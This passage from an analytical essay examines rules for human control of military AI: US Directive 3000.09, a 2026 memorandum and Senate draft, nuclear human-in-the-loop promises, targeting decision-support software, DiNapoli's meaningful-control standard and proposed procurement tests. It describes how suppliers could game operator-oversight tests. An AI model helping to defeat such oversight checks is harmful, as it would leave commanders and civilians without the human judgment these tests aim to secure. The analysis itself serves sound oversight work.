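On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year (Crowell & Moring, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*). The stated purpose, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That month Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a quick rewrite might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

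The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Meanwhile, it was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin work by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's approved mission is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement doesn't mention human judgment, though the directive would still apply to the weapons.

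Congress may add its own rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, with adequate data to monitor it. These requirements give a person a role in overseeing a machine that is already running. The draft also requires records of the data and logic behind target selection, which would be more useful to investigators of a strike like the one on Minab than another operator control.

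### The nuclear exception

In its 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. DiNapoli quotes a 2024 White House framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove that human from the loop. Both documents were executive policy, which a later president can replace without Congress.

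The word "informing" extends the promise to decision support, such as software a president would use to find out whether missiles are on their way. The Senate draft is narrower. It would forbid using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban using AI to choose targets.

The promise guarantees only that a person is present, not that they have Petrov's understanding of the warning system or his thirty minutes.

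### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons. DiNapoli uses three programs that the US Army tried together in 2020 to show how much this leaves out. TITAN gathers and combines data from many sensors, Prometheus uses the data to recognise threats and produce coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches each target with a weapon. Together they perform most of the steps in the barn's data path, but the directive covers none of them because none is a weapon.

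UN talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap. Even a strict treaty would not cover a system like Maven, in which people approve the targets, unless states widened its scope. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises an expert panel at which the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska said that systems able to carry out their own decisions had monopolised international debate. Experts in the UN talks widely agree that human control is essential, but states have not agreed on what "meaningful human control" means, and the United States has repeatedly rejected it as a standard. The group of experts works by consensus and was due to report to a review conference in 2026.

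Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in 2024, covers AI across defence, including software that only advises. It puts five ethical principles into practice. One of them, "human-centricity", means assessing a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. Those people include the family in the farmhouse, whom a design centred on the commander may leave out. However, a team could assess these effects and still choose a detector without first describing the commander's decision.

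| Rule | Where it starts | Does it reach decision-support software? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon and what it can do by itself | Not if the software is separate from a weapon |
| 2022 nuclear promise | A person's place in the loop | Yes, if the software is critical to informing the president |
| Senate draft of June 2026 | Ways to supervise and stop a system | Possibly, since it covers military AI as well as weapons |
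| JSP 936 | A system's effects on people | Yes |
| UN talks | Autonomous weapons | Largely not |

### DiNapoli's standard of control

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would apply one standard, meaningful human control, to all AI used in targeting, including programs that nominate targets. He considers control generally meaningful if a person keeps the ability "to understand and shape" what the system does. People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking towards a busy road with his own child and a neighbour's. The father has taught his own child to stop at the road, but may need to hold the other child's hand.

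This standard doesn't require anyone to be able to stop each attack. Three of the four earlier definitions that DiNapoli compares, including one from the ICRC, do require a way to intervene, but he considers this too narrow and out of step with what states do. He points to C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells and can fire by itself. On the view he adopts, the engineers who decided what counts as a threat and tested the result are exercising control when it fires.

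Trading control in one role for control in another is the weakest part of the proposal. Testers can measure how often a detector is wrong, but they can't know who will be asleep in the barn. Patriot's built-in criteria for anti-radiation missiles had the same limit. The ICRC is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none during an attack.

DiNapoli thinks US practice on autonomous weapons already resembles his standard. If so, adopting the standard would most affect software like Prometheus. Its developers would have to show that they understand how it produces its output, which may be difficult with a large neural network. DiNapoli accepts understanding based on extensive testing, and notes that Kepler described how planets move long before Newton explained why.

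### Levels that begin with the machine

In the second part of "Losing the Loop", Annett and Giordano set out five levels of autonomy and the human involvement that each requires:

| Level | What the machine does | The person's role | What people need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Decides, with structured reliance on the machine | Question its assumptions and logic |
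| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and intervenes | Hold reviews and intervene at set points |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High | Directs itself in complex settings | Oversees strategy, away from the action | Validate it before use and limit it through doctrine |

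This repeats the machine-centred starting point, because the machine's autonomy determines the row and the person's role follows from it. It also fits poorly with Annett and Giordano's own view that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. The operator in the barn example, who has 45 seconds and a cropped picture, uses a level 2 system. A captain who spends an evening setting limits on automatic fire uses a level 4 system, yet she may exercise far more judgment than the operator.

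The levels can still help someone decide how to use an existing machine. Annett and Giordano want commanders to adjust the level to the mission and the risk, which lets the decision shape the machine's role. A human-centred team could read the table from right to left, starting with what the commander has to judge about the barn and then choosing the highest level at which she could still judge it.

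### Five checks for a buyer

Project Agincourt, the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, has said that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. Such events could also show how well a system supports human judgment, if the organisers measure more than hits and cost. They could use these checks:

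| Check | Evidence to ask for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did a description of the human decision come before the software requirements? | Dated drafts of both, and interviews with the people who do the job | Inferred from the case for starting with the human task |
| Does the person have information that the machine didn't select? | A list of the sources on the screen, traced to their origins | Advice on cross-checking in Woodcock; the tracing is inferred |
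| How much time does each decision get at peak load? | Timed logs from the busiest hour of an exercise | Advice on time to deliberate in Woodcock; the peak-load test is inferred |
| How many planted errors do people catch? | Separate results for wrong and right recommendations | Inferred |
| Can the task continue if the machine fails? | Results from an unannounced shutdown | The Senate draft asks for manual control; the shutdown test is inferred |

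**The order of the documents.** A supplier can pass the first check by writing the description last and tailoring the commander's needs in it to the product. A buyer should therefore ask which features the team changed or dropped because of the description. If there were none, the description probably came too late to affect the design. Dates can also be misleading because teams may alternate between watching people use a system and redesigning it, as Klonowska told the panel.

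Only this check directly concerns the order of design. A team that started from a detector could pass the other four, and its system would probably be a better purchase than one that passed only the first.

**Independent information.** At the same panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC recommended cross-checking information so that users don't rely only on the machine's output. A supplier could appear to provide this by adding a second window that draws on the same database. Annett and Giordano describe a related problem, in which staff assess a strike through the same data systems that led to it, so the system seems to confirm its own conclusions. Testers could put a false record in the main database and see whether another source available to the operator contradicts it. They should also log how often she uses that other source, such as a radio link to a patrol, because she may not have time to.

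**Time at the busiest moment.** Davison also asked whether users have time to deliberate, and whether the law of armed conflict in effect sets a speed limit. An average can hide the answer. Suppose that two operators spend three-quarters of their time on nominations and receive 600 in ten hours. That gives them 90 seconds for each. But if 300 of the nominations arrive in one hour, the time for each falls to

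$$\frac{3600 \times 2 \times 0.75}{300} = 18\ \text{seconds}$$

A supplier could improve the figure by bringing extra reviewers to the test, or by counting the time a file stays open while the operator works on something else. The testers should use the normal night shift and record what each person is doing.

Testers could plant wrong recommendations in an exercise and count how many the operators reject. The errors should include omissions, such as a launcher that the detector failed to mark. Testers also need to count the correct recommendations that operators reject, because operators who reject nearly everything would otherwise score well. A supplier could cheat by choosing obvious errors or warning the operators.

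A fair test needs many cases. If operators catch 28 of 40 planted errors, their measured rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{40}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points either way. If the testers plant one error in every hundred nominations, to keep them realistically rare, they need 4,000 nominations to include 40. At 90 seconds each, that is 100 hours of review. The Senate draft would put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

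**Working without the machine.** A manual mode doesn't prove that a crew can take over. In August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. DiNapoli recounts that the destroyer's touch-screen steering system was in a backup manual mode, which let other stations on the ship take control. Control moved to another station by accident, and the confused crew failed to regain it in time. Federal investigators found that the system's design had made such errors more likely.

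Testers could switch off the software without warning during a busy hour, then count how many decisions the staff still make and how many are right. A supplier might keep spare analysts nearby or switch to a second copy of the same program, so the testers should allow only the backup that the unit would have in the field. On a ship with eight seconds to stop a missile, nobody could take over the whole task by hand. The captain would need to show what backup she had arranged beforehand, such as cover from another ship, and the testers could shut down her system to see whether that backup worked.
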